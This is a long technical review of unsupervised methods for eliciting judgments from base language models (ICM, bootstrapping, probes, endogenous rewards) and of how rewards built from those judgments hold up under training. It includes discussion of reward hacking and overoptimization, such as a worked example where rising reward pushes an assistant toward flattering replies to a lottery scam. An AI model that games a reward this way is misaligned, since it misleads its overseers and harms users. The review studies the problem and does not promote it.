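Hacking a unit test means making faulty code pass an automatic check. Claims 1 and 2 must have opposite labels, as must claims 3 and 4, so only four of the 16 ways to label the claims are allowed. The probabilities in the table, invented to show the arithmetic, are those the model assigns to each label given the other three. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

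| Labels for claims 1–4 | Probability of each label | P | I | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.50 | −2.77 | 0 | −138.6 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

The first row has the best score of the three consistent rows. The second row is nearly as orderly because its labels follow the rule "more harmful". It scores worse only because the claims contain the word "harmless", and the model is less likely to use "True" for the opposite. ICM therefore has a way to identify which side is true, which CCS lacks. In the third row, honesty is labeled harmless and honest code harmful, so the labels predict one another poorly.

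With these numbers, labelling everything "True" gets the best score despite its contradictions. Wen and colleagues found that maximising U alone left many contradictions, so the search also repairs them directly.

The search starts with about eight examples that have random labels. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick an example, which may already have a label, favouring those with logical links to examples already in the set.
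2. Give it the label that the model finds more probable after seeing the rest of the set.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent pair of labels for the two examples and keep the best-scoring pair.
4. Accept the change if U rises. If U falls by an amount Δ, accept it with probability exp(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on.

Suppose claim 1 starts with the wrong label, "True". When the search reaches claim 2, the model may favor "True" for it too. The repair step compares "True, False" with "False, True" and can correct the starting label. This is probably why the method's accuracy fell only moderately in a test where every starting label was wrong.

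ICM uses the model's probabilities for the next word, not its hidden states. Its success is therefore evidence about what a base model will write after seeing suitable examples. ICM can't reveal a fact, such as the maker of the Volvo B58, if no prompt leads the model to express it.

### Truth, mathematics and helpfulness

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three main tasks. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and the model had to mark each proposed answer as true or false. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and the model had to judge whether a worked solution was correct. For Alpaca, it had to say which of two replies to a user was more helpful and harmless. The researchers fine-tuned base Llama 3.1 models on the labels that ICM produced, using the 8-billion-parameter version for GSM8K and the 70-billion-parameter version for the other two tasks.

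| | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model without examples | 60% | 48% | 50% |
| CCS, best layer | 63.0% | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Fine-tuned on GPT-4o's labels | 81.9% | 75.1% | 65.2% |
| Fine-tuned on ICM's labels | 90.9% | 77.0% | 68.0% |
| Fine-tuned on supplied labels | 92.0% | 78.1% | 65.5% |

The supplied labels for TruthfulQA and GSM8K were correct. Each Alpaca label was one person's opinion, while the test answers were the majority view of four people. ICM therefore predicted the majority slightly better than training on individuals' opinions did. Wen and colleagues later used a version of ICM to train a reward model for a Claude assistant.

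The coherence of the labels seems to matter as well as their accuracy. Models that saw ICM's labels as examples did better than models that saw equally accurate labels with random errors. ICM's mistakes presumably follow a pattern that is natural to the model, so they disrupt the task less.

ICM failed when the poem labeled as better was the one that mentioned the sun. The instructions asked only which poem was better, so no method could have guessed this preference. The failure isn't a defect in the search, but it means ICM can return labels for a concept its user didn't have in mind, and the score alone wouldn't reveal the mistake.

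### How much simpler prompting achieves

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues asked which parts of ICM were responsible for these results (*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, 2026). They first gave base models a few examples with random labels. On the three main tasks, this closed 53% to 93% of the gap between a prompt with no examples and a prompt with many correctly labelled ones. On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example brought performance within a percentage point of that with correctly labelled examples.

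The labels can't have taught the models what "helpful" means, because they were random. The examples probably just showed the models to answer "True" or "False", and the models worked out what to judge from the wording of the claim. This is decent evidence that base models readily use a concept of helpfulness when a prompt names it, but weaker evidence for ICM, because matching correct labels shows little on a task where the labels barely matter.

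Random labels were not enough on GSM8K, where accuracy stopped at about 61%, compared with 68% for correct labels. So Shrivastava and colleagues had the model label some examples, used those labelled examples to prompt it in a second round, and removed contradictions after each round. This procedure, called consistent bootstrapping, recovered 83% to 100% of the gap across the tasks. It also used much less compute than ICM, which took hours to label 256 examples on four high-end processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

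A replication attempt using Wen and colleagues' own code and settings couldn't reproduce some of ICM's results. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Without correct labels to measure accuracy against, a user wouldn't have known when to stop the search.

The advantage of correct labels also grew with more data. Wen and colleagues trained on about 2,000 examples per task. With about 30,000, training on supplied labels gained roughly 10 percentage points, while the simple methods without labels gained less, and in most cases nothing. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that large training runs teach a model something new, which elicitation can't do. They didn't test ICM with that much data.

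### Base models on moral benchmarks

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral questions using four base models: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-13B. On a sample of 2,024 items from Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgments such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model. The labels were more accurate than the answers of the post-trained versions, even when those versions saw labelled examples.

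On ETHICS, the results varied with the kind of question:

| | Without examples | ICM |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, Llama 8B | 65% | 86% |
| Commonsense, Mistral-7B | 67% | 96% |
| Duty and justice, Llama 8B | about 58% | about 80% |
| Utilitarian, Llama 8B | 52% | 60% |
| Utilitarian, Mistral-7B | 49% | 60% |
| Utilitarian, Llama 70B | 76% | 82% |

The utilitarian task is to pick the more pleasant of two scenarios, and the differences can be slight. In one item, a child playing hide-and-seek either giggles when caught or gets tired enough to nap without whining. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the poor scores to the difficulty of weighing consequences for different people, but the task doesn't really require that. One would expect a model with a general sense of good and bad to do well on pleasantness, so the low scores suggest that this sense is too coarse, at least in small models, to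 rank two pleasant scenarios.

The researchers also tested 8,094 statements about human rights, each naming one of 213 social groups. The base models failed to affirm the rights in 12.0% of cases and the post-trained models in 9.9%, compared with 4.1% for ICM. Some of these failures may not be prejudice, since a model that rejects "poor people are equal before the law" could be describing how courts treat the poor. All the models made far fewer errors when the statements used "should", which fits this explanation.

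These results are the most direct evidence so far that base models can produce conventional moral verdicts without moral labels. They don't show whether those verdicts are the model's own or those of an ordinary, decent writer, because the correct answers in both collections are the judgments of most annotators.

### Whether the models had seen the answers

These benchmarks might have been in the models' training data, in which case ICM could be recovering memorised answers. Wen and colleagues couldn't inspect Llama's training data, but memorisation seems less likely because they had reworded the tasks as true-or-false claims and the base models scored close to chance when given no examples.

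The poor scores without examples are only weak evidence against memorisation, though. Base models often do badly on true-or-false questions until the prompt shows them the format, which would hide memorised answers as well as genuine judgments. Shrivastava and colleagues found that a stray space at the end of Wen and colleagues' prompts had made the models predict a number instead of a word. ICM's success on Anthropic's private data for training assistants is better evidence, because that data can't have been in the base model's training text.

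The moral benchmarks are more worrying because the models may have been trained on them. ETHICS dates from 2021, before any of the four models, and some of its longer commonsense cases come from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. A base model's training data could include both the story and the verdict. Norm Bank includes part of ETHICS, so the two aren't independent tests. The simplest check would be to write new scenarios after a model's training data ends and see whether accuracy stays at 86% or 96%.

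### What people still supply

ICM needs no labels in principle, but people still decide a great deal. They write the claim to be labeled, and changing "more harmless" to "more polite" would presumably change the labels. They also choose the examples, which in these benchmarks typically include a fair mix of right and wrong answers. For a real application, Wen and colleagues expect people to write the principles that the labels should follow and check that the model interprets them as intended.

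People also write the constraints, which can contain information about the correct labels. Wen and colleagues describe the TruthfulQA constraint as a ban on calling two different answers true, but Shrivastava and colleagues found that it used the correct labels. Any two answers to a question had to get the same label if their correct labels matched, and opposite labels if they didn't.

One TruthfulQA question is about the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government, and four of the proposed answers are London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four have the same correct label, so the rule required ICM to label them all true or all false. They can't all be the biggest, so "false" is the easy choice even without any knowledge of Saint Petersburg. The TruthfulQA accuracy of 90.9% is therefore not a fair measure of what a base model can do without labels. The GSM8K and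 Alpaca constraints don't have this problem.

Removing the constraints made the results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca, ICM then almost always gave every example the same label.

### Harder data

Standard benchmarks are also unusually tidy. Canavan and colleagues built messier ones and used them to test several methods on base Llama 3.1 models. One method was bootstrapping, which produces labels about as accurate as ICM's with less compute. They didn't test ICM.

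The methods may pick up another property that stands out more than truth, as when they sorted political claims by leaning. When the researchers added a line to each GSM8K problem saying that a professor favoured one of two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra exclamation marks and question marks usually reduced accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2, so the damage seems to depend on how much the distraction affects the model. The instructions often didn't stop the methods from picking up another property. When the prompt asked whether comments on a news site were sexually explicit, most methods' labels matched the comments' toxicity about as well as their explicitness, or better.

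Real data can also be badly unbalanced. A fraud detector, for example, may have almost no scams to learn from. Canavan and colleagues tested this with sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained only on labelled comparisons of numbers, such as whether one is larger than another, scored 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter one.

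The effect of imbalance was hard to predict. On GSM8K, CCS worked as well as usual or better when all the training solutions were wrong, but significantly worse when all were right.

The third difficulty is overconfidence, and it matters most for moral judgments. The researchers mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims that have no agreed answer, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. A good method would give the mathematics very high or very low scores and the political claims scores in the middle. They measured this with

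relative confidence = ½ Var(mathematics scores) / Var(all scores)

with the two kinds of claim in equal numbers. The result is close to 1 if the political scores stay near the middle, and 0.5 if the two kinds of scores are spread in the same way. Every method without correct labels for the task scored below 0.6, including some that judged the mathematics well. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the same work, the researchers add that bootstrapping ended up classifying every politically liberal answer as correct.

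A liberal might not see that as an error, but nothing in the method justified the confidence. A developer who used the labels as a reward would unintentionally train a model to take one side of a political dispute. Combining many probes or adding some easy labelled examples helped with some of these problems but didn't reliably solve any of them.

### Coherence as regularization

It is still puzzling that a model can improve by learning from its own labels, since no new information comes in. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue that the information comes from pretraining. They define the coherence of a set of labels as its joint probability according to the model, on a logarithmic scale:

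C = log₂ p(y₁) + log₂ p(y₂ | y₁) + log₂ p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) + …

The negative of C is the number of bits needed to encode the labels using the model's predictions. Labels that follow a familiar rule take fewer bits than arbitrary ones. Choosing coherent labels is therefore a form of regularization, which means preferring simple explanations so that a model doesn't fit chance patterns in its data.

Qiu and colleagues' main theorem concerns a learner with N labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The learner maximises its accuracy on the labelled examples minus a penalty that grows with the number of bits and shrinks as N increases. They prove that the guaranteed minimum accuracy is highest when the probabilities behind the code are as close as possible to the process that generates the answers. A pretrained model is usually the closest available approximation to that process.

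ICM's score is slightly different, because ICM predicts each label from all the others instead of only the earlier ones. Suppose a model gives two labels a one-half probability of both being "True" and a one-half probability of both being "False". Each label is certain once the other is known, so ICM gives "True, True" a perfect score of 0. The joint probability is one half, equivalent to 1 bit, because it includes the uncertainty about the first label, which ICM's score leaves out.

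The same thing can happen with whole concepts. Suppose an ideal predictor assigns a 99% probability to the labels on some poems reflecting quality and a 1% probability to them reflecting whether the poem mentions the sun. After enough examples, it can predict every hidden label under either rule, so ICM scores the two rules equally. The joint probability still favours quality, because the predictor's initial probabilities lower the log probability by 6.6 bits for the sun rule and by almost nothing for quality. In this idealised case, ICM's score has the same weakness that Farquhar and colleagues proved for CCS, in that an arbitrary rule can do as well as the intended one. In practice, ICM may favour familiar concepts because its search begins with only a few labels and real models are worse at picking up odd rules.

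The theorem provides only limited support for treating coherent answers as true. It assumes some correct labels, and the case without any depends on a conjecture. It also defines accuracy as agreement with whatever process produced the answers. If that process is people writing on the internet, the most coherent answer to whether humans use only ten percent of their brains could be the popular but false one.

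*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) provides evidence that coherence isn't specific to truth. The researchers used ICM with Llama-3.1-70B to predict the opinions of different groups, such as people from a particular country, without any examples of their answers. On a collection of international survey questions, predictions were 71.7% accurate when the prompts contained ICM's labels and 71.2% accurate when they contained the groups' real answers. On another opinion survey, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. But the method made no significant difference for Nigeria or Russia, and it made the predictions for Brazil worse.

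ICM can therefore recover the typical views of Jordanians or Turks about as well as their real answers can, although the groups disagree and can't all be right. When a prompt names no group, the labels must still reflect some point of view, and a high coherence score doesn't show whose.

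## Turning internal judgments into a reward

In reinforcement learning, the assistant writes new answers, a scorer gives each one a number, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Labels on a fixed list of examples aren't enough by themselves, because the scorer has to work on text that nobody has labelled. The scorer is usually a reward model, which developers fit to people's choices between pairs of answers.

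Researchers have tried three ways of building the scorer from what a language model has already learned. Wen and colleagues trained a reward model on labels that a base model produced with a version of ICM. Prasad and colleagues scored answers with probes on a model's hidden states. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated an "endogenous reward" from the scores a model gives each possible next token.

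| | What the reward reads | What people or other AI models supply | Model the reward comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on ICM labels | The base model's written verdicts on pairs of answers | The claim to judge, the answers to compare, a ban on contradictions | Claude 4 Sonnet, base |
| Probes | Hidden states | Grading rules, and another AI model's labels | Gemma-3-12B, post-trained |
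| Endogenous reward | Next-token scores for the answer itself | The prompts and the training text | Qwen2.5-7B, post-trained, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base |

None of these projects derived a reward from a base model's hidden states without using labels, although that would be the most direct way to use judgments that don't appear in the model's text.

### An assistant trained on a base model's labels

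ICM normally puts all the labelled examples into one prompt. The conversations that companies use to train assistants can be thousands of tokens long, so a large collection won't fit. Wen and colleagues replaced the long prompt with fine-tuning:

1. The base model labels every comparison without seeing any examples.
2. Where labels contradict each other, the most confident one stands and the others change to match it.
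3. The researchers divide the comparisons into groups. For each group, they train a copy of the model on the labels of all the other groups, and that copy relabels the group.
4. They repair contradictions again, train the model on the new labels, and return to step 3.

Step 3 tends to keep a label only if a model can predict it from the other labels, so the procedure still favours labels that follow a common rule. It closely resembles the simpler bootstrapping that Shrivastava and colleagues tested, but adds the precaution that no copy relabels an example it has just trained on.

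The Claude 4 Sonnet base model labelled 5,000 pairs of answers in this way, using the claim "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". Wen and colleagues fine-tuned it on those labels to make a reward model, and made a second from production-grade human labels. They used each reward model to train an assistant for 250,000 episodes on mathematics, coding and instruction-following tasks.

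To compare the assistants, Wen and colleagues had both answer prompts from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and scored the answers with a production-grade reward model for Claude 4 Opus. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. It also learned faster, by a factor of about 2.5 on the two chat categories. The researchers suspect that the human labels were better for mathematics and code. This is plausible, since a labeller can test a program by running it but can only give an opinion on whether a reply is tactful.

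These scores measure how highly another reward model, the judge, rated the answers, not how highly people would rate them. If Anthropic trained the judge largely on human preferences, as is usual, the assistant did well by a standard it had never trained on, which would be impressive. But the judge and the label-free reward model both come from Claude models, so they may share biases, such as scoring long or apologetic replies higher. Canavan and colleagues found that label-free methods often pick up a more conspicuous property than the intended one. If the judge also gave higher scores for that property, the assistant's scores could rise without any improvement in its answers.

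Wen and colleagues also tested the reward models directly, by measuring how often they chose the better of two answers on RewardBench. Trained on 5,000 comparisons, the label-free version averaged 0.69 when built from Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.79 when built from Claude 4 Sonnet. The Haiku version scored slightly higher than one trained on the same number of human labels, but the Sonnet version scored lower, mainly because of difficult chat questions and one set of mathematics questions. Most of the reward models did little better than guessing on these, but the Sonnet model trained on human labels reached 0.66. Either this lost accuracy hardly matters when training an assistant, or the judge did not detect its effects.

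The label-free method had a clearer advantage when human labels were scarce. With 5,000 unlabelled comparisons, it beat training on 512 human labels by 15.2% for Haiku and 6% for Sonnet.

*Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, reports more favourable results from the same project with smaller models. A label-free reward model built from Claude 3 Haiku beat its human-supervised counterpart on RewardBench, and a Claude 3.5 Sonnet preference model also preferred the assistant trained with the label-free model. Wen and colleagues expect label-free methods to overtake human labels once models are much better than people at the task. So far, at 5,000 comparisons, the stronger model has benefited more from human labels, perhaps because people can still judge these tasks well.

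This kind of reward separates judging a text from writing it. A base model that would end the scam email by requesting a card number may still answer "False" when asked whether that ending is more honest than one telling the customer to phone the bank. The reward model is trained on that answer. But as with ICM's moral labels, the answer may only reflect what a typical careful writer would say.

### Probes as the reward

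Prasad and colleagues wanted the post-trained Gemma-3-12B to make fewer false claims in long factual answers. If it writes, for example, that Marie Curie won her first Nobel Prize in 1905, one probe marks the date as a checkable claim and another estimates the probability that the claim is false. If the estimate is high enough, Gemma gets the passage again in a separate prompt and must maintain, retract or correct the claim. Two more probes score the reply, one for retractions and one for corrections. A reply giving the right year, 1903, should score well on the correction probe.

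The probes' training judgments all came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, another company-trained model. It picked out about 5 million claims in Gemma's answers and checked them using web search. It found 65% supported and 23% unsupported, and had too little information to decide the rest. It also graded Gemma's attempts to correct or retract the unsupported claims. On new answers, the probe for false claims scored a false claim above a true one 94% of the time.

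The full reward for a reply is

R = legibility × relevance × probe score

The original Gemma gives the first two scores in writing, and the probe gives the third. The three scores are multiplied, so a garbled reply gets a low reward even if its probe score is high. The probe reads the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as that copy processes the trained model's reply. Training can therefore change the reply but not the network that the probe reads. Retracting a claim is easier than correcting one, so the researchers also pushed the model towards a fixed ratio of 60 corrections to 40 retractions.

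The finished system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original Gemma when it made 32 attempts at each repair and kept the best. That figure has three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims unaided | 10 |
| Repairs inserted into the answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Repairs resolve the false claims themselves | 13 |

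If a developer trained the model and then removed the probes, only the 10 points would remain. The rest depends on running the probes while the model writes. When the researchers left the repairs out of the running text, the total reduction was 31%. The original Gemma, with no reinforcement learning, achieved about the same reduction when they attached the probes and inserted its own repairs. The training did improve the repairs, but much of the 58% is evidence that the probes are useful as monitors rather than as rewards.

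The 10 points don't seem to come from saying less. The trained model made an average of 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, and its scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. But the complete system's probes caught only 56% of the false claims, and the system failed to deal properly with 42% of those.

Prasad and colleagues generated 256 repairs for each false claim and chose among them using either the probes, which read Gemma's hidden states, or Gemma's own written ratings from 1 to 10. The probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. They conclude that Gemma represents a good ranking of the repairs but can't express it when asked. As in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments on hidden knowledge, part of the gap may arise because the probes had learned from graded examples.

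The probes make supervision cheaper but don't remove it, since they imitate Gemini's verdicts and people wrote the rules for what counts as a good correction. The researchers spent about $3,818 on computing rewards for the first 300 training steps, and estimated that paying Gemini to score the same replies would have cost about $344,000. Gemini also judged the final results, using much the same instructions, so the evaluation could share mistakes with the training data. The researchers checked many of Gemini's labels by hand, which gives some protection against this.

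A base version of Gemma might support similar probes, since truth and harm probes mostly kept working when other researchers moved them between base and post-trained models. But recognising that a reply properly corrects a mistake in an assistant's answer is more specialised than recognising that Seattle isn't in France.

### Deriving the endogenous reward

Li and colleagues claim that any model trained to predict text already contains a general reward model, which a formula can extract without labels or further training. This is a bolder claim than either of the other projects makes.

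The formula comes from reinforcement learning. Let the state s be the text so far, the action a be the next token, and s′ be the text with that token added. Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect from choosing a and continuing well. The value of a state combines the Q of every possible token:

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

V is a soft version of the maximum, since the largest Q contributes most. A writer who wants high reward but also likes some variety would choose each token with probability

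π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

A language model turns its logits into probabilities in exactly this way, with the logits in place of Q.

Inverse reinforcement learning uses an expert's choices to find the reward that would explain them, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses a given reward to find good choices. In Li and colleagues' version, this means finding the Q that makes the expert's choices most probable. If the expert is whoever wrote the training text, that is the same as training a model to predict the next token, so the model's logits are already a solution.

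All that remains is to recover the reward. Q is the immediate reward plus the value of the state that follows, so

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′)

The scam email again runs up to "please confirm your", and for simplicity the model has only two options at each step. It gives "card" a logit of 2 and "identity" a logit of 0. After "card", it gives "number" a logit of 1 and "details" a logit of 0. The answer then ends, where V is 0.

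| Token | Logit Q | V before the token | V after the token | Reward | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| card | 2 | 2.127 | 1.313 | 0.687 | −0.127 |
| number | 1 | 1.313 | 0 | 1.000 | −0.313 |
| Total | | | | 1.687 | −0.440 |

The two totals differ by 2.127, which is V for the prompt. This always happens, because each V in the middle of an answer is subtracted at one token and added back at the next:

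r(answer) = log π(answer | prompt) + V(prompt)

V(prompt) is the same for every answer to that prompt, so the reward ranks finished answers by how likely the model was to write them. "Card details" has a log-probability of −1.440 and a reward of 0.687, both exactly 1 lower than for "card number". An ending that told customers never to share their card details would get an even lower reward if the model gave it a lower probability.

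The endogenous reward restates the model's output, so it can't reveal a judgment that differs from what the model writes. Li and colleagues derive the same equation and observe that answers common in the training data will receive higher rewards. They also warn that a model could reward itself for text that fits its learned patterns but is false or harmful, and suggest occasional corrections from people or fixed rules.

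### What the proof assumes

The derivation is sound, but calling the result a reward for good answers requires an assumption about the training text. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the proof treats this text as near-optimal demonstrations by experts. That is reasonable for a collection of carefully checked solutions to mathematics problems, but not for the web text used to train a base model, where even a thief's emails would count as expert demonstrations of how to behave.

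A follow-up, *LC-ERD* (2026), describes the reward hidden in a pretrained model's logits as one for the "logical consistency of the data", but nothing in the derivation involves the data's logical consistency. Applied to a model trained entirely on horoscopes, the same steps would extract a reward that is highest for the most typical horoscope.

Li and colleagues also prove a limit on how much preferences based on the endogenous reward can differ from those based on the expert's true reward. The probability of preferring one answer to another differs by at most Hε/2, where H is the number of tokens and ε is the largest error in the model's log-probability for any token. Since two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, the limit is only informative for a 1,000-token answer if every log-probability is accurate to within 0.002.

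The paper's second theorem concerns a model trained on its own endogenous reward. The bound on its shortfall from the expert grows in proportion to H, while the bound for the original model grows with H². The intuition is that small mistakes compound when a model only imitates, and aiming for a high total reward can correct them. But a model that fully maximised this reward would always write its most probable answer. That may help with mathematics, if the most probable solution is usually right, but in the scam example it would raise the chance of "card number" from 64% to 100%, making the scam more reliable.

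### How Li and colleagues scored answers

Li and colleagues used a different formula in their experiments, a weighted sum of the rewards. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks with every token, on the grounds that early tokens influence later ones. In their reinforcement learning and on one benchmark, it shrank by 5% per token, so the first 45 tokens of a long answer carried about 90% of the total weight. On another benchmark, RM-Bench, it shrank by 7% per token until it reached a minimum of 0.03 at about the fiftieth token.

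With these weights, the partly arbitrary values in the middle of an answer no longer cancel out. For example, adding 5 to both logits after "card" changes none of the model's probabilities, so next-token training doesn't favor either version. The plain total stays at 1.687 because the reward for "card" falls by 5 and the reward for "number" rises by 5, but the total with the 5% discount falls from 1.637 to 1.387. The scores in the experiments therefore depend on how probable an answer's opening is and on offsets in the logits that the theory doesn't connect with quality.

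On RM-Bench, where the task is to pick the better of two answers, this method averaged 70.2%, and the best of four reward models trained on preference data averaged 70.1%. The result is less remarkable than it looks because the endogenous reward came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developers had already post-trained to write answers that people like. Its probabilities should therefore reflect people's preferences.

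The scores by subject fit this explanation. The method chose correctly 91.2% of the time on safety and 84.7% on chat, but only 56.7% on mathematics and 53.2% on code, where guessing would give 50%. A chat model usually starts refusing in its first few words, where the weights are concentrated. The safety score may therefore largely measure whether Qwen was inclined to refuse.

The reinforcement learning experiment comes closest to testing a base model, since it started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training the model on its own endogenous reward raised its average over five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0% to 38.8%. Wen and colleagues point out that even random rewards have improved Qwen models' benchmark results, so a gain of this size doesn't show that the reward tracked good mathematics. In a sample from Li and colleagues, the model drifts into writing Python code and inventing its output before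 this training, but gives a concise solution afterwards. Making a model's most typical text more likely could reduce such rambling without any judgment of whether the solution is correct.

### Whether asking for a verdict helps

To keep the reward from simply restating what the model would write, a developer can show the model a finished answer, ask "Is the answer correct?", and use the probability of "Yes" as the reward. Li and colleagues present this as a special case of their method. This reward differs from the probability of the answer itself, because a base model may assign a high probability to a scam email and still assign a high probability to "No" when asked whether the email is honest.

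Their theory doesn't justify this step, though. The answer is now part of the prompt, so V(prompt) varies between answers and can't be left out of the formula. For a one-token reply, the endogenous reward is the logit for "Yes". Suppose one answer leads to logits of 3 for "Yes" and 3 for "No", and another leads to 2 and 0. The probability of "Yes" is 50% for the first answer and 88% for the second, but the endogenous reward is 3 for the first and 2 for the second. Li and colleagues get the sensible ranking, with the second answer higher, because they leave out V(prompt).

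Li and colleagues' scoring prompts contain an instruction, a query and the response, without a request to judge the response. The reward comes from the probability of the response's tokens, and changing the instruction changes the reward. The method picked the answer preferred for academic users 77% of the time with instructions written for academic users, but only 30% of the time with instructions for entertainment. Li and colleagues take this to mean that developers can direct the reward with a prompt. We would also expect this result from a model that predicts what different writers would say. An instruction to be honest would make honest responses more likely and so raise their reward, but the method would still rank responses by what the described writer would probably say.

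On RM-Bench, asking Qwen for a yes-or-no verdict was less accurate overall than the weighted token rewards (64.6% compared with 70.2%), but more accurate on the benchmark's hard pairs (57.8% compared with 49.4%). So a verdict seems to add information where the probability of the answer doesn't help, at least in this post-trained model.

Asking a base model for verdicts means returning to Wen and colleagues' approach, in which a person chooses the question and the model answers it.

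## Whether such rewards survive training

A base model may correctly judge whether most ordinary emails are honest. But when developers use its verdicts to train another model, that model's emails stop resembling ordinary ones, because training favours whatever text scores highest, including text that the base model misjudges.

### How an accurate reward goes wrong

Suppose a customer asks an assistant whether an email announcing a lottery win is real. The assistant can give a blunt warning, a vague answer or warm congratulations. Their true quality is 1, 0 and −1, but the reward scores politeness and good luck as if they were good advice, so it gives them 1, 0 and 2. Before training, the assistant writes the congratulations only 1% of the time. If we sample two replies of different kinds at that point, the reward ranks them correctly about 96% of the time.

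Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Ideally, it gives each reply a new probability proportional to

original probability × exp(βr)

where r is the reward and β is how hard the training pushes.

| β | Warning | Vague answer | Congratulations | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 78% | 19% | 4% | 0.85 | 0.74 |
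| 2 | 83% | 7% | 10% | 1.03 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 73% | 2% | 24% | 1.22 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 29% | 0.1% | 71% | 1.71 | −0.42 |

At first, training mostly replaces vague answers with warnings, and quality improves. Later, congratulations replace most other answers. The reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would think the model was steadily improving.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect. They used a large reward model in place of people, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and then optimised answers against the smaller ones. The simplest way to do this is to write many answers and keep the one with the highest reward. With that method, the large model's score followed

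R = d(a − bd)

where a and b are fitted constants and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the answers have moved from the original model's. The score rises until d = a/2b and then falls. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results.

If the reward were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, quality would rise more slowly than the reward but would keep rising. Gao and colleagues point out that quality would fall only with some other kind of error, such as one concentrated in unusual text that training makes more likely.

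Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible improvement depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, the gain in true quality is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of quality among answers, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. A law of this form fitted their experiments closely, using reward models built on Qwen3 base models. The logarithm makes extra data surprisingly weak. With p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the data limit by only about 38%.

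Developers can also use the formula to estimate roughly how far to train, since pushing K much beyond the logarithm risks overoptimization. But the formula assumes that everything the reward captures about quality comes from the comparisons. A label-free reward gets its information from pretraining, so developers have no M from which to calculate how far they can safely train.

The pattern also appears outside artificial set-ups. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes models trained on scores from written grading criteria. On medical questions, the training reward climbed to 72%, while the score on a separate test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. Law is probably closer to moral judgment than medicine is. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), training a legal-reasoning model lowered its accuracy by 43 percentage points, while its answers became 86 words longer, with more citations and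 more legalese.

### Confidence and majority votes

A developer without labels could reward a model for being confident. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, did this with a measure called self-certainty. For each token of an answer, it is

−(1/V) Σ log(V pⱼ)

where V is the number of tokens the model could write next, pⱼ is the probability it gives to token j, and the sum runs over all of them. The reward is the average over the answer. It is 0 if the model considers every token equally likely. With only two possible tokens, probabilities of 90% and 10% would score 0.51.

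The researchers trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared rewarding self-certainty with rewarding correct answers and with majority voting, which rewards an answer if it matches the most common one among the model's attempts.

| Reward | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH500 (harder mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
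| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |

Training on self-certainty nearly matched supervised training in mathematics and did better in programming. Random rewards have also improved some Qwen models, but they made performance collapse in this study's control experiment. Some of the gains from self-certainty may come from learning to respond in the right format. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B initially wrote repetitive nonsense and solved 0.2% of the GSM8K problems. After training on self-certainty, it solved 71.1%, and it is very unlikely to have learned that much arithmetic from its own confidence.

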